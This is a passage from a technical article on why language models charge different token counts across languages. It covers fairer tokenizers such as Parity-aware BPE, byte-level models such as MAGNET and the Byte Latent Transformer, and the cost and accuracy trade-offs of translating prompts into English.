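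New answers generated under separate limits gave almost the same differences. At 1,024 tokens, scaling the limit changed accuracy by at most 0.15 points, because nearly all the eventual correct answers had already appeared. Qwen still scored 41 points lower when it reasoned in Thai than when it first translated the problem into English. A tight limit can create a gap between languages, but Qwen's gap at 1,024 tokens has other causes.

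### Comparing style fairly

Tokens are the right unit for a bill or a context window. To find out whether a model is wordier in one language, it is better to compare texts in the same language. A researcher could translate the English answers into Norwegian and calculate

$$R = \frac{\text{length of the Norwegian answers}}{\text{length of the English answers translated into Norwegian}}$$

Both texts are Norwegian, so the premium cancels out, and words, characters and tokens should give similar results. Translations tend to be longer than originals, which makes *R* somewhat too low. Repeating the calculation with the Norwegian answers translated into English would show how large this error is.

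*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) also measures length against a reference text, counting how many characters an answer has beyond the shortest sufficient one. Its prompts are all in English. A multilingual version would need a reference answer in each language, and a ratio instead of a difference because a hundred characters hold far more in Chinese than in English. *Removable and Irreducible* (2026) estimates content by compressing text as a sequence of written characters, so that text in scripts with three-byte letters doesn't look longer. General-purpose compression works poorly on short texts, so this method suits a collection of answers better than a single one.

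The prompts have to match as well. Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a planned experiment, with no results yet, in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*. It would vary the languages of the question, the reasoning and the answer separately. To test the answer language, they would copy the model's state after it finishes reasoning and add a short code that selects one of eight languages. English would get a code in the same form as the others, which removes the problem with the Norwegian instructions. The answer would also have its own token allowance, so long reasoning couldn't use it up. However, that allowance is the same in every language, so it would have to be large enough for the language with the highest token premium. Recording why each answer stopped, as Goyal and Ray did, would show whether it was.

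Detecting a difference in format takes many more questions than detecting a difference in length. If Claude really used lists in 75 percent of French answers and 64 percent of German ones, a study would need roughly 270 independent answers per language to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Baluta had 36 per language, from twelve prompts.

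## Fairer vocabularies: Parity-aware BPE, larger vocabularies and a French prototype

Developers can start lowering token premiums by changing the merge rule, since ordinary BPE favors the languages with the most training text. In August 2025, Foroutan and colleagues published Parity-aware BPE, a variant that makes each merge for the language that needs the most tokens at that point.

### Merging for the worst-compressed language

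The method needs a large training text sorted by language and a small parallel text. At each step, it encodes the parallel text with the merges learned so far and finds the language with the highest token count:

$$L^{*} = \arg\max_{L} N(L)$$

It then counts adjacent pairs only in that language's part of the training text, merges the most frequent pair, and applies the merge to every language.

The invented corpus of 22 English and 3 Swahili words shows the difference. The parallel text is "this is the sea" and "hii ni bahari", ties between the languages go to English, and the vocabulary again has room for six merges.

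| Merge | English tokens before | Swahili tokens before | Language chosen | Pair merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 | English | t + h |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | Swahili | h + i |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | English | th + e |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | Swahili | hi + i |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | English | i + s |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | Swahili | n + i |

(Every Swahili pair occurs only once, so the choice among them is arbitrary.)

The English sentence takes 7 tokens and the Swahili one 8, compared with 4 and 11 under ordinary BPE, so the premium falls from 2.75 to 1.14. The two sentences total 15 tokens either way, but the training corpus, which is mostly English, grows from 33 tokens to 41 because *this* and *sea* no longer have their own vocabulary entries.

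Only the learning stage changes. The finished tokenizer applies its merges in order like any other BPE tokenizer, so existing software can run it.

A language can get stuck in last place under this rule. If nearly all its words are already single tokens, further merges hardly help, yet the rule would keep choosing that language. A "window" variant therefore limits how often the method can choose the same language within the last 100 merges. A "hybrid" variant uses ordinary BPE for the first half of the merges and the parity rule for the second half.

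### The Gini coefficient of token costs

To measure how evenly a tokenizer treats languages, Foroutan and colleagues borrow the Gini coefficient from research on income inequality. Let *c*₁ to *c*ₙ be the average number of tokens per sentence in *n* languages, on parallel text. The coefficient adds up the differences between all pairs of languages and scales the total:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lvert c_i - c_j\rvert}{2n\sum_{k=1}^{n}c_k}$$

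The result is 0 when all languages need the same number of tokens and approaches 1 when one language accounts for nearly all the tokens. In the toy example, the Gini coefficient is 0.233 for ordinary BPE and 0.033 for Parity-aware BPE.

Foroutan and colleagues trained tokenizers on 30 or 60 languages from two web collections, FineWeb2 and mC4. They measured compression as the number of parallel sentences per token, weighting every language equally.

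| Training text | Languages | Vocabulary | Gini, ordinary BPE | Gini, Parity-aware BPE | Change in overall compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2 | 30 | 128,000 | 0.064 | 0.007 | +0.4% |
| mC4 | 30 | 128,000 | 0.067 | 0.027 | −0.8% |
| mC4 | 30 | 256,000 | 0.056 | 0.028 | −2.0% |
| mC4 | 60 | 128,000 | 0.144 | 0.083 | −4.5% |

The paper's headline figure, an 89 percent reduction in inequality, comes from the first row. When 60 languages share the same number of entries, the reduction is only 42 percent, and the loss in compression is larger.

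Training ordinary BPE on the same number of documents in each language reduces inequality in token counts, but less than Parity-aware BPE does. On mC4 with 30 languages, it lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.067 to 0.051. Parity-aware BPE works even with little parallel text. With 100 sentences instead of 997, its coefficient on FineWeb2 was 0.014, compared with 0.064 for ordinary BPE.

### Does the fairer vocabulary hurt the model?

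To check quality, Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and tested them in 22 languages. Compared with ordinary BPE, the hybrid version scored higher in 14 languages, lower in 6 and the same in 2. Most differences were within the margin of error, but that margin was wide and some scores were close to chance, so the test could have missed a modest loss in quality. The hybrid tokenizers in these models were trained on mC4 and reduced inequality by 54 to 60 percent. The researchers reported no quality test for the tokenizer that reduced it by 89 percent.

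An independent test was less favorable. In *Equity with Efficiency*, Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026) compared tokenizers with 90,000 entries on 11 languages used in Southeast Asia, including English and Chinese. For each tokenizer, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same text. About 90 percent of the sentences were English.

| | Ordinary BPE | Parity-aware BPE |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.220 | 0.028 |
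| Average premium | 1.73 | 1.24 |
| Tokens in the training text | 72 billion | 82 billion |
| Training time | 68 hours | 87 hours |
| English sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 54.4% | 53.2% |
| Cause and effect, several languages (XCOPA) | 61.0% | 58.7% |
| Translation from English (BLEU score) | 13.4 | 11.4 |

As in the toy example, the fairer tokenizer needs more tokens for a text dominated by English, in this case 14 percent more. The model with this tokenizer also scored lower on all eight quality measures, and the difference was statistically significant on two of the three English tests.

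The lower scores may reflect how little text some languages had. Lao supplied 236 of the million sentences used to train the tokenizers and about 10,000 of the 100 million used to train the models. The extra Lao entries may be too rare for the model to learn much about them, as Meister and colleagues suspected for Tamil. Foroutan and colleagues used a more even mix of languages, which could explain why they found no such loss.

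Lee and colleagues still recommend Parity-aware BPE as the default for the region. Their results support using it to make costs more equal, but contain no evidence that it improves answers.

Another approach is to build a separate vocabulary for each language and then combine them. In *MoTo*, Altıntaş and Raffel (2026) trained 21 tokenizers with 8,000 entries each. Removing duplicates left a combined vocabulary of 119,716 entries. The software identifies a document's language and uses that language's tokenizer. In models with about a billion parameters, this method gave better results than Llama 3's tokenizer in 18 of the 21 languages and matched it in English, even though English had only 8,000 entries.

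Part of that gain probably comes from matching the tokenizer to the model's training text, since ordinary multilingual BPE trained on that text also beat Llama's tokenizer in most languages. Altıntaş and Raffel trained only one model per setting. Their method also requires knowing the language in advance, which is awkward for text that mixes two.

### What a larger vocabulary adds

A larger vocabulary has room for more languages, although Brahma and colleagues found that each doubling helps less than the one before. Somide compared African languages on tokenizers with 100,000 to 262,000 entries. Some of the Ethiopic figures here are calculated from his averages, and the Latin-script column leaves out Afrikaans.

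| | Entries | Mean African premium | Latin script | Ethiopic | N'Ko |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | 3.27 | 2.22 | 9.26 | 8.82 |
| Qwen3 | 152,000 | 2.63 | 2.17 | 4.94 | 5.96 |
| Llama 4 | about 200,000 | 2.46 | 2.00 | 3.24 | 8.86 |
| o200k (OpenAI) | 200,000 | 2.70 | 1.79 | 7.08 | 8.92 |
| Aya Expanse (Cohere) | 255,000 | 3.00 | 2.09 | 7.72 | 8.89 |
| Gemma 4 | 262,000 | 2.38 | 1.99 | 2.65 | 8.73 |

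Because these are ratios of tokens per word, they are reliable for comparing tokenizers on one language but not for comparing languages.

Somide calls the improvement from Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 the clearest evidence that a larger vocabulary helps. But Meta also trained Llama 4 on 200 languages with ten times as much multilingual text, so the improvement may not come from the larger vocabulary alone. OpenAI's vocabulary is about the same size as Llama 4's, but its Ethiopic premium is more than twice as high, so the choice of entries evidently matters more for Ethiopic than the number of entries.

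N'Ko is an even clearer example, with a premium between 8.6 and 8.9 on ten of the eleven tokenizers, regardless of vocabulary size. Each N'Ko letter takes two bytes in UTF-8, so o200k's 10.9 tokens per word is about what a five-letter word would need with no merges. If o200k is using no merges for N'Ko, adding one vocabulary entry for each of the only 64 positions Unicode reserves for the script would roughly halve the token count. Qwen3's lower premium suggests that it already has some of these entries.

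Larger additions cost parameters, because each entry needs a vector as long as the model's internal width. At a width of 2,048, as in the models that Lee and colleagues trained, 100,000 extra entries add

$$100{,}000 \times 2{,}048 = 204.8 \text{ million parameters}$$

Many models store a second table of the same size for predicting the next token, which brings the total to about 410 million parameters. That would make a model of 1.5 billion parameters 27 percent larger. For Llama 3 70B, which has a width of 8,192, two such tables would add 1.6 billion parameters, or 2.3 percent.

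The extra entries also slow the model down, since it computes a score for every entry at each step. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (Signe, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) compared a shared vocabulary of 387,000 entries with single-language vocabularies of 24,000. English text took 58 percent longer to process with the shared vocabulary in a model with half a billion parameters, but only 7 percent longer in one with 30 billion.

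Splitting text into too many tokens slows down both small and large models. With Qwen3's tokenizer, Telugu text took 8.2 times as long to process as with a dedicated Telugu tokenizer in the small model and 6.6 times as long in the large one. A company with a large model therefore has little reason to limit its vocabulary, but a model meant for a phone needs a more selective one. Signe and colleagues propose training with the full vocabulary and then loading only the entries for the languages a user needs. In their timings, this was within 4 percent of the speed of a single-language tokenizer.

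### Baracoda FR, a tokenizer for French

Serval, of Baracoda AI Labs, tested how many tokens a vocabulary designed for French could save. His prototype, Baracoda FR, has 131,072 entries, the same as Mistral's Tekken, but he trained it only on French, English and some Python code. Before the final test, he finalized the tokenizer and chose six collections of French and English text that he had not used to design it.

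| Text | Tokens compared with Tekken |
|---|---|
| French, final test | −11.5% |
| English, final test | −3.7% |
| Python code | −2.7% |
| Breton | +3.7% |
| Occitan | +5.6% |
| Spanish | +30% |
| German | +38% |
| Chinese | +107% |

The prototype saves tokens in French by using vocabulary entries that Tekken gives to other languages, so text in those languages would take more tokens. Even text in two regional languages of France takes slightly more tokens with the prototype than with Tekken.

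Some of the savings come from how Serval handles digits rather than French words. On a set of 1,000 sentences, its first version used 8.7 percent fewer tokens for French than Tekken. Keeping up to three digits together increased the saving to 10.4 percent, while separating short forms such as *l'* and *qu'* from the next word increased it only to 8.9 percent. Serval warns that grouping digits may make a model worse at arithmetic.

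Vocabulary size matters too. CroissantLLM, an earlier French-English model, has a tokenizer with 32,000 entries. When Serval trained his own design at about that size, it used about as many tokens as CroissantLLM's tokenizer on most written French and 9 percent more on transcribed speech.

Baracoda FR is only a tokenizer, and no model uses it.

### Adding tokens to a finished model

A developer can extend a model's vocabulary instead of replacing it. The usual method is to train a second tokenizer on text in the new language, add the entries the model lacks, and give each one a starting vector, such as the average of the vectors for the pieces it replaces. Further training then adjusts the new vectors and often the rest of the model.

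A BPE tokenizer may never produce some of the appended tokens. Signe and colleagues give the example of *aikaisemmin*, Finnish for "earlier". If a developer adds Finnish merges after English ones, the English merges e + m and m + in apply first and join the letters in the wrong places. The tokenizer then cannot assemble the Finnish word, and its entry takes up space in the vocabulary without shortening any text. A better method continues BPE training from the old merges, so that every new entry builds on pieces the tokenizer produces.

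Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's vocabulary in what he calls a simple implementation. The French premium fell from 1.56 to 1.43, still above Tekken's 1.31. If the English count stayed the same, French text needed about 8 percent fewer tokens than before. Blocked merges may be one reason for the small gain.

Replacing the whole vocabulary is more ambitious. Serval points to two methods for moving a trained model to a new tokenizer, FOCUS and TokAlign. He measured only token counts, not how such a change affects a model's answers. According to Signe and colleagues, methods that replace tokens depend on good starting vectors and need further training to maintain performance.

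Altıntaş and Raffel come closer to testing how well a model works with an extended vocabulary. They kept Llama 3's tokenizer for English and added a 16,000-entry tokenizer for each of 20 other languages, for a total of 323,711 entries. The model did better than their version with 8,000 entries per language. But they trained it from scratch, so they didn't face the main difficulty of a retrofit, which is teaching new tokens to a model that has already learned to work without them.

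### Equal counts or fewer tokens?

A lower premium can mean only that English takes more tokens, as it did at the French end of Serval's training-mix experiment. Between the first and last versions of his prototype, the French premium on news text rose from 1.18 to 1.20 even though French took fewer tokens, because the English count fell by a larger proportion. On the set of 1,000 sentences, CroissantLLM has a slightly lower premium than Baracoda FR (1.12 compared with 1.14) but uses 12 percent more tokens for the French text.

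The Gini coefficient has the same limitation, because doubling every language's token count leaves it unchanged. Suppose one tokenizer needs 100 tokens for a text in English and 300 for the same text in Amharic. A second that needs 300 for both would have a perfect score, although it triples the English bill and doesn't lower the Amharic one. A third that needs 120 for English and 200 for Amharic would score worse than the second, but an Amharic speaker would clearly prefer it.

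Parity-aware BPE itself does not aim for the second outcome. Its rule tries to lower the highest count, so it too would prefer 200 tokens for Amharic to 300. English loses out only because the vocabulary is limited and some of its entries go elsewhere. Measuring success by the Gini coefficient can still hide who gains. In the test by Lee and colleagues, the average premium of the four non-English languages in Latin script (Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese) fell from 1.30 to 1.26. If English took 14 percent more tokens, as the mostly English training text did, their actual counts changed by a factor of

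$$\frac{1.26 \times 1.14}{1.30} \approx 1.10$$

Text in these languages would therefore take about 10 percent more tokens than before, despite the lower premium. By the same calculation, text in Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Thai, whose average premium fell from 2.18 to 1.22, would take about 36 percent fewer. Judging this trade-off requires weighing a large reduction in tokens for a few users against a small increase for many. The Gini coefficient is not enough to do this, because it counts Lao and English equally regardless of how many people use each.

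A tokenizer designer could reasonably accept somewhat higher token counts in English, because English starts with the lowest counts and Altıntaş and Raffel found no drop in English test scores with only 8,000 English vocabulary entries. But English-speaking customers would still pay for the extra tokens, and a provider whose traffic is mostly English would need more computation overall.

The conflict nearly disappears when the vocabulary is large enough. Signe and colleagues trained an ordinary BPE tokenizer with 384,000 entries on 21 languages. In each of the six lower-resource languages they report, it used 1 to 8 percent fewer tokens than a 24,000-entry tokenizer trained on that language alone. But at the same number of entries per language, a vocabulary for 200 languages would need about 3.7 million entries. A single embedding table with a width of 2,048 would then have about 7.5 billion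 parameters.

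## Models that read bytes and learn their own segments

A model can read text one character or one byte at a time, without a vocabulary. It then has no merge rules that favor English, but the same content still takes more characters or bytes in some languages than in others. Petrov and colleagues measured this for CANINE, which reads characters, and ByT5, which reads UTF-8 bytes.

| Length relative to English | Characters (CANINE) | Bytes (ByT5) |
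|---|---|---|
| Yue Chinese | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Japanese | 0.44 | 1.27 |
| Arabic | 0.88 | 1.60 |
| Tok Pisin | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Burmese | 1.24 | 3.51 |
| Shan | 1.42 | 3.94 |

Shan takes about 4.5 times as many units as Yue Chinese on both models. Most of the gap in bytes for Burmese and Shan comes from their three-byte letters. For Tok Pisin, a creole written in plain Latin letters, the whole gap comes from the number of characters.

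Shan's ratio to English falls from 15.05 on GPT-4's tokenizer to 3.94 in bytes because the English sequence grows much more than the Shan one. If an English token covers about 4.5 bytes, a text of 100 English tokens becomes 450 bytes, while its Shan translation goes from 1,505 tokens to about 1,770 bytes.

### Shorter codes for morphemes

One remedy is to change how text is encoded as bytes. *MYTE* (Limisiewicz, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) gives short byte codes to morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as *play* and *-ed*. It uses Morfessor, a program that finds likely morphemes without annotated examples, to choose about 4,096 morphemes for each of 99 languages.

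To make room for morpheme codes, the encoding rewrites each capital letter as a marker followed by the lowercase letter, which frees 26 byte values. One serves as the marker, and 24 others begin those codes. Each of eight groups of scripts has its own codes of two, three and four bytes, and the two-byte codes go to the group's 64 most useful morphemes. A four-character Burmese morpheme takes twelve bytes in UTF-8 but at most four in this encoding.

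The table shows the average length of a FLORES-200 sentence before and after.

| | UTF-8 bytes | MYTE bytes | UTF-8, relative to English | MYTE, relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 131 | 109 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Burmese | 460 | 136 | 3.53 | 1.25 |
| Amharic | 223 | 138 | 1.71 | 1.26 |
| Greek | 284 | 185 | 2.18 | 1.70 |
| Vietnamese | 181 | 180 | 1.39 | 1.65 |
| Santali | 365 | 365 | 2.80 | 3.35 |

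Among the 99 languages, the worst ratio fell from 3.5 to 1.7. English text became shorter while Vietnamese text hardly changed in length, so the ratio for Vietnamese rose. Santali gained nothing because it was not among the 99 languages and none of them uses its script.

Limisiewicz and colleagues then trained models with up to 1.23 billion parameters on these codes and compared them with ByT5 models trained for the same number of steps. At the largest size, the new models took an average of 27 milliseconds to process a sentence in both Latin and non-Latin scripts, while ByT5 took 28 for Latin script and 37 for non-Latin scripts. After further training on specific tasks, the new models scored higher than ByT5 in low-resource languages on question answering (75.3 against 73.2), but lower on name recognition (80.8 against 81.5) and on semantic parsing, which turns a request into a structured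 command (19.6 against 25.1).

The paper also reports a large gain in predicting text, but the ByT5 figures behind it are doubtful. The small ByT5 model needs about 12 bits per byte in Tamil, while assigning equal probability to all 256 byte values would need only 8. In English, the large ByT5 model predicts much worse than the small one. Both kinds of model learned to fill gaps in a text, so scoring them on whole sentences may partly explain these figures.

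### A boundary predictor for each script

Even with MYTE, an English sentence has about four times as many bytes as it has tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer. Newer designs therefore group bytes into segments inside the model. Small outer layers read and write bytes, and the large middle part runs once per segment.

In *MAGNET*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2024) let the model learn where segments end. Two transformer layers first turn each byte into a vector *h* that also reflects the bytes before it. A small network, the boundary predictor, converts this vector into the probability that a segment ends there:

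$$\hat{b}_t = \sigma(\text{MLP}(h_t))$$

Here MLP is the small network and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. During training, the model samples boundaries from these probabilities, using a method that allows the boundary predictor to learn from errors in predicting the text. It then averages the vectors within each segment and passes the averages to the ten middle layers.

Left alone, the predictor could mark every byte as a boundary. A penalty therefore pushes the share of bytes that end a segment toward a target, β. An earlier model of this kind, Dynamic Token Pooling, used one target for all languages. MAGNET has a separate predictor and target for each script:

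$$\beta_{\text{script}} = \frac{1}{\text{average bytes per word}}$$

The averages are about 5 bytes for English, 10 for Russian and 20 for Telugu, and each of these languages sets the target for its group of scripts. Ahia and colleagues give the example "Fellow wrestlers also paid tribute to Luna", which has 43 bytes in English and 148 in Telugu. At one segment per 5 bytes, the sentence has about 9 segments in English and 30 in Telugu. At one per 20 bytes, the Telugu version has about 7.

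On FLORES-200, MAGNET split Bengali, Hindi and Telugu into roughly a fifth as many segments as Dynamic Token Pooling or ordinary BPE did. It was faster than a model without segments, and slightly faster than Dynamic Token Pooling in Hindi.

The longer segments reduced accuracy in those three languages. Ahia and colleagues put the average loss at 5 percent, but it was far larger on one task, identifying a text's topic. These averages come from their results for each language.

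| | Bytes per segment (Latin, Cyrillic, Indic) | Six languages in Latin or Cyrillic script | Bengali, Hindi and Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| No segments | 1, 1, 1 | 73.4% | 66.4% |
| MAGNET | 3, 6, 12 | 76.1% | 57.4% |
| MAGNET | 5, 10, 13 | 74.9% | 62.2% |
| MAGNET | 5, 10, 20 | 77.2% | 51.9% |

The last setting, which aims for one segment per word in every script, widened the accuracy gap from 7 to 25 points. The losses were smaller in other tests. For example, Telugu accuracy fell by only about two points when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy may fall because a Telugu word often carries as much meaning as several English words, yet the model has to fit it into a vector the same size as the one for a single English word. These models have only 126 million parameters, so a larger one might lose less accuracy.

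Setting the target by script also doesn't close some gaps between languages. Tok Pisin would have the same target as English but still need 28 percent more segments. For Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, developers would need another way to choose the target.

### H-Net and its single target

A later design, H-Net, places boundaries by comparing neighboring vectors. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, compute two vectors at each byte, *q* and *k*, and use the cosine of the angle between *q* and the previous byte's *k*:

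$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos(q_t, k_{t-1})\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A new segment, called a chunk, starts when *p* is at least 0.5. The vectors should diverge where the text moves on to something new, such as the next word.

Like MAGNET, H-Net uses a penalty to steer the model toward a target chunking rate. With a target of one chunk per six bytes, it produced chunks of just under five bytes in English, about the length of a GPT-2 token. The largest version has 1.6 billion parameters. With the same data and computation, H-Net did better than a model with a BPE tokenizer, and its lead was wider in Chinese. On a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to, H-Net scored 66.3 and the tokenized model scored 59.9.

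These results show that learned chunks can work well in Chinese, but not that one model would treat Chinese and English alike. The main experiments used only English text. If a multilingual H-Net averaged the same number of bytes per chunk in every language, its chunk counts would differ by the same ratios as the byte counts, so Burmese would take 3.5 times as many chunks as English.

### Cutting where the next byte is uncertain

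The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), a Meta model, has no target for each script either. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, trained a separate byte model with 100 million parameters to estimate how uncertain the next byte is. The measure is entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v=0}^{255} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

The entropy is 0 bits if the next byte is certain and 2 bits if four values are equally likely. A new segment, called a patch, starts wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but the rest of "Mozart" is easy after the M. The large model therefore runs at the M and can skip the other letters.

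This rule could favor languages that the small model already predicts well. Pagnoni and colleagues used one threshold for all languages, chosen to give a certain average patch size across the whole training mix. In a language with little training text, the small model's predictions will often be uncertain, so the text will break into more patches and need more computation. *ByteSpan* (2025), which uses a similar measure to build an ordinary vocabulary, warns that for this reason a rising threshold may add fewer entries for rare scripts.

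Two things work in the other direction, toward fewer patches. Some of the extra bytes in non-Latin scripts are easy to predict, such as the first byte of an Ethiopic letter, and the rule can absorb them into longer patches. The largest BLT model also used a different version of the rule, which starts a patch when entropy rises sharply from one byte to the next. If every byte in a language is about equally hard to predict, this version starts few patches. Patch counts on parallel text would show which effect is stronger, but the published patch sizes are averages over the training mix.

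Pagnoni and colleagues compared BLT's translations for 27 languages with those of a model that used Llama 3's tokenizer. Both models had 8 billion parameters and the same training data. The scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Into English, tokenizer | Into English, BLT | From English, tokenizer | From English, BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
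| Bengali | 4.7 | 12.7 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Georgian | 1.7 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Khmer | 4.4 | 9.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Amharic | 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Thai | 17.9 | 18.1 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| Vietnamese | 31.2 | 31.0 | 28.4 | 23.7 |
| Average of 27 | 12.1 | 14.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 |

BLT translates from rare scripts better than the tokenized model does, which is some evidence against the worry that its patching works poorly for them. But a score of 3 or 7 is still far too low for a usable translation, and BLT is worse than the tokenized model at translating into Thai and Vietnamese.

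### Follow-ups and converted models

Grouping bytes into segments seems to make models somewhat less accurate at predicting text. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) ranks several designs by how well they predict text in 200 languages. The model that processed every byte separately ranked best, the one with a tokenizer did poorly on average, and those that grouped bytes into segments came in between.

Most follow-ups are small or build on existing designs. *FLEXITOKENS* (2025) covers six languages in four scripts, but its models were too small to do much better than guessing on exam questions. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) extends BLT, with about one patch per four bytes, and *KazByte* (2026) adapts Alibaba's Qwen models to read Kazakh as bytes.

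Converting a trained model to read bytes takes less compute than training a new one, but it can preserve the old tokenizer's gaps between languages. The Bolmo method wraps a tokenized model in layers that read and write bytes, and trains a boundary predictor to copy the original tokenizer's cuts. In *The Right Byte First*, Kim (2026) examined Bwen-8B, a conversion of Qwen3-8B. In each of 18 languages that Qwen's tokenizer splits heavily, Bwen kept at least 97 percent of the original cuts. Across 17 languages in Indian and Southeast Asian scripts, it used 6.19 times as many patches per character as in English, compared with a ratio of 6.10 for Qwen's tokenizer.

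Many of those cuts fall inside a written character, for example between a consonant and its vowel sign. Kim calculates that deleting these mid-character cuts from the training target would reduce the ratio from 6.10 to 2.25.

UTF-8 makes such a target hard to learn. Bolmo's predictor looks only one byte ahead, but in Hindi a vowel sign that continues a written character can start with the same byte as a letter that begins a new one. When Kim trained small predictors on an alternative encoding that puts the more informative byte first, the error rate at these decisions fell from 8.76 to 0.06 percent. The error rate was 8.62 percent with the same encoding in the opposite byte order, so the improvement came from the order, not the shorter text.

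BLT and Bwen are the largest of these models, at 8 billion parameters each, and BLT was trained on about 4 trillion bytes. All of them are research models, and none of the papers describes a commercial service that runs on one.

### What a bill would count

A provider whose models don't use tokens would still need a unit to charge for. Google's Cloud Natural Language service charged by the character in 2023, when Petrov and colleagues described it. With that pricing and the ratios above, Burmese customers would pay 24 percent more than English customers for the same content, and Yue Chinese customers would pay 69 percent less. If the provider charged by the byte, Burmese customers would pay 3.5 times the English price.

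Patches would follow the provider's costs more closely, although the outer layers still process every byte. If those layers account for a share *a* of the computation for English, the cost of a text relative to English is roughly

$$C = a \times \text{byte ratio} + (1 - a) \times \text{patch ratio}$$

With *a* at 10 percent and equal patch counts, Burmese would cost 0.1 × 3.51 + 0.9 = 1.25 times as much as English.

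If a service charged by the patch, customers would find it hard to check their bills in advance. In BLT, the same sentence can have fewer patches when it follows similar text, because repetition makes the sentence easier to predict. The provider can also change the threshold after training. Pagnoni and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.6 to 0.1, which improved the model's answers but created more patches, so the same text would cost more on the same model.

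## Changing the language, the script or the price instead of the tokenizer

People who use a finished model can't change its tokenizer, but they can change the text they give it. The best-known method is to translate the question into English, have the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. Translation also uses tokens, so this doesn't always save money.

### What translation costs

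In this example, a question and its answer would each need 1,000 tokens in English, and tokens are billed at GPT-5's launch prices of $1.25 per million for input and $10 per million for output. With a premium of *P*, each text needs 1,000 × *P* tokens in the customer's language. The translator reads the customer's question and writes it in English, then reads the English answer and writes it in the customer's language. The table compares a premium of 1.4, about that of French on o200k, with one of 7, about that of Amharic in Câmara's counts.

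| Cents per query | Premium 1.4 | Premium 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1.58 | 7.88 |
| Answer in English, translation not counted | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| The same, translated by the same model | 3.83 | 10.13 |
| The same, translated at a tenth of the price | 1.40 | 2.03 |

A model that does its own translating never saves money here, however high the premium. It still has to read the original question and write the final answer in the customer's language, and the English versions come on top. A cheaper translator can save money. If the question and answer are equally long and both models split text alike, the translator's price, as a fraction of the main model's, has to be below

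$$f = \frac{P - 1}{P + 1}$$

This is one-sixth at a premium of 1.4 and three-quarters at 7. Somide considers translation worthwhile mainly for languages that no model handles well, and for accuracy rather than cost. That seems right for French. But at Amharic's premium of 7, a cheap translator would cut the bill by 74 percent, if one exists that translates the language well enough.

Translation also saves money when the model reads the same document many times. At the prices above, translating a document once with the main model pays for itself by the 24th reading if the premium is 1.4, and by the third if it is 7. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, translation takes until the 226th and 16th readings to pay for itself.

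A longer answer can cancel the savings from a shorter prompt. In *Cross-Lingual Token Arbitrage*, Çolak (2026) used a small local model to translate and shorten coding tasks written in Turkish, Arabic and Chinese. Prompts shrank by 34 to 47 percent on three older commercial models. But GPT-3.5's answers grew by 42 percent, and because output tokens cost more than input tokens, its bill rose by 15 percent. The bill hardly changed for GPT-4o and fell by 12 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

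Translating text into English can also lower accuracy. In *Lost in Compression*, Lukauskas (2026) used a small open model to translate reading passages from five European languages into English for GPT-5.4-mini. The English passages took 35 to 44 percent fewer tokens, not counting the translation model's own work. Translation took one to two seconds per passage on a laptop. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points for Polish, 10 points for Estonian, and amounts in between for the other three languages. These figures are rough because there were 60 questions per language, and they may understate the loss because the passages were originally translated from English.

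Deleting the less informative words from a prompt, another common way to save tokens, works poorly outside English. Lukauskas tested LLMLingua-2, a tool trained on English examples, and measured how much a shortened passage still helped the model compared with no passage. When the tool kept about a third of the tokens, the English passage kept 57 percent of its benefit, the Lithuanian passage kept 10 percent, and the Chinese passage was no more useful than having no passage.

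### Whether translation improves the answers

Translation can greatly improve a model's accuracy in languages it understands poorly. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on math problems, with GPT-4.1 as translator. *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the much larger DeepSeek V3.1 on exam questions.

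| Percent correct | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, translated | DeepSeek, direct | DeepSeek, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.9 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Bengali | 82.9 | 91.2 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| Swahili | 32.5 | 84.8 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| Yoruba | 8.5 | 78.4 | 39.0 | 61.6 |
| Korean | 89.6 | 90.9 | 36.1 | 84.8 |

The gain for Yoruba math is probably inflated, because GPT-4.1 had translated those problems from English into Yoruba before translating them back.

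DeepSeek's direct score in Korean looks like an error. A fault in how the software read the answers would explain it better than Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the models saw very little Korean in training. Llama 3.3 70B also scored only 37 percent when asked directly, but it reached 78 percent with a different prompt that was still in Korean. Excluding Korean lowers the average gain from translation from 9.3 points to 4.9 across the remaining nine languages.

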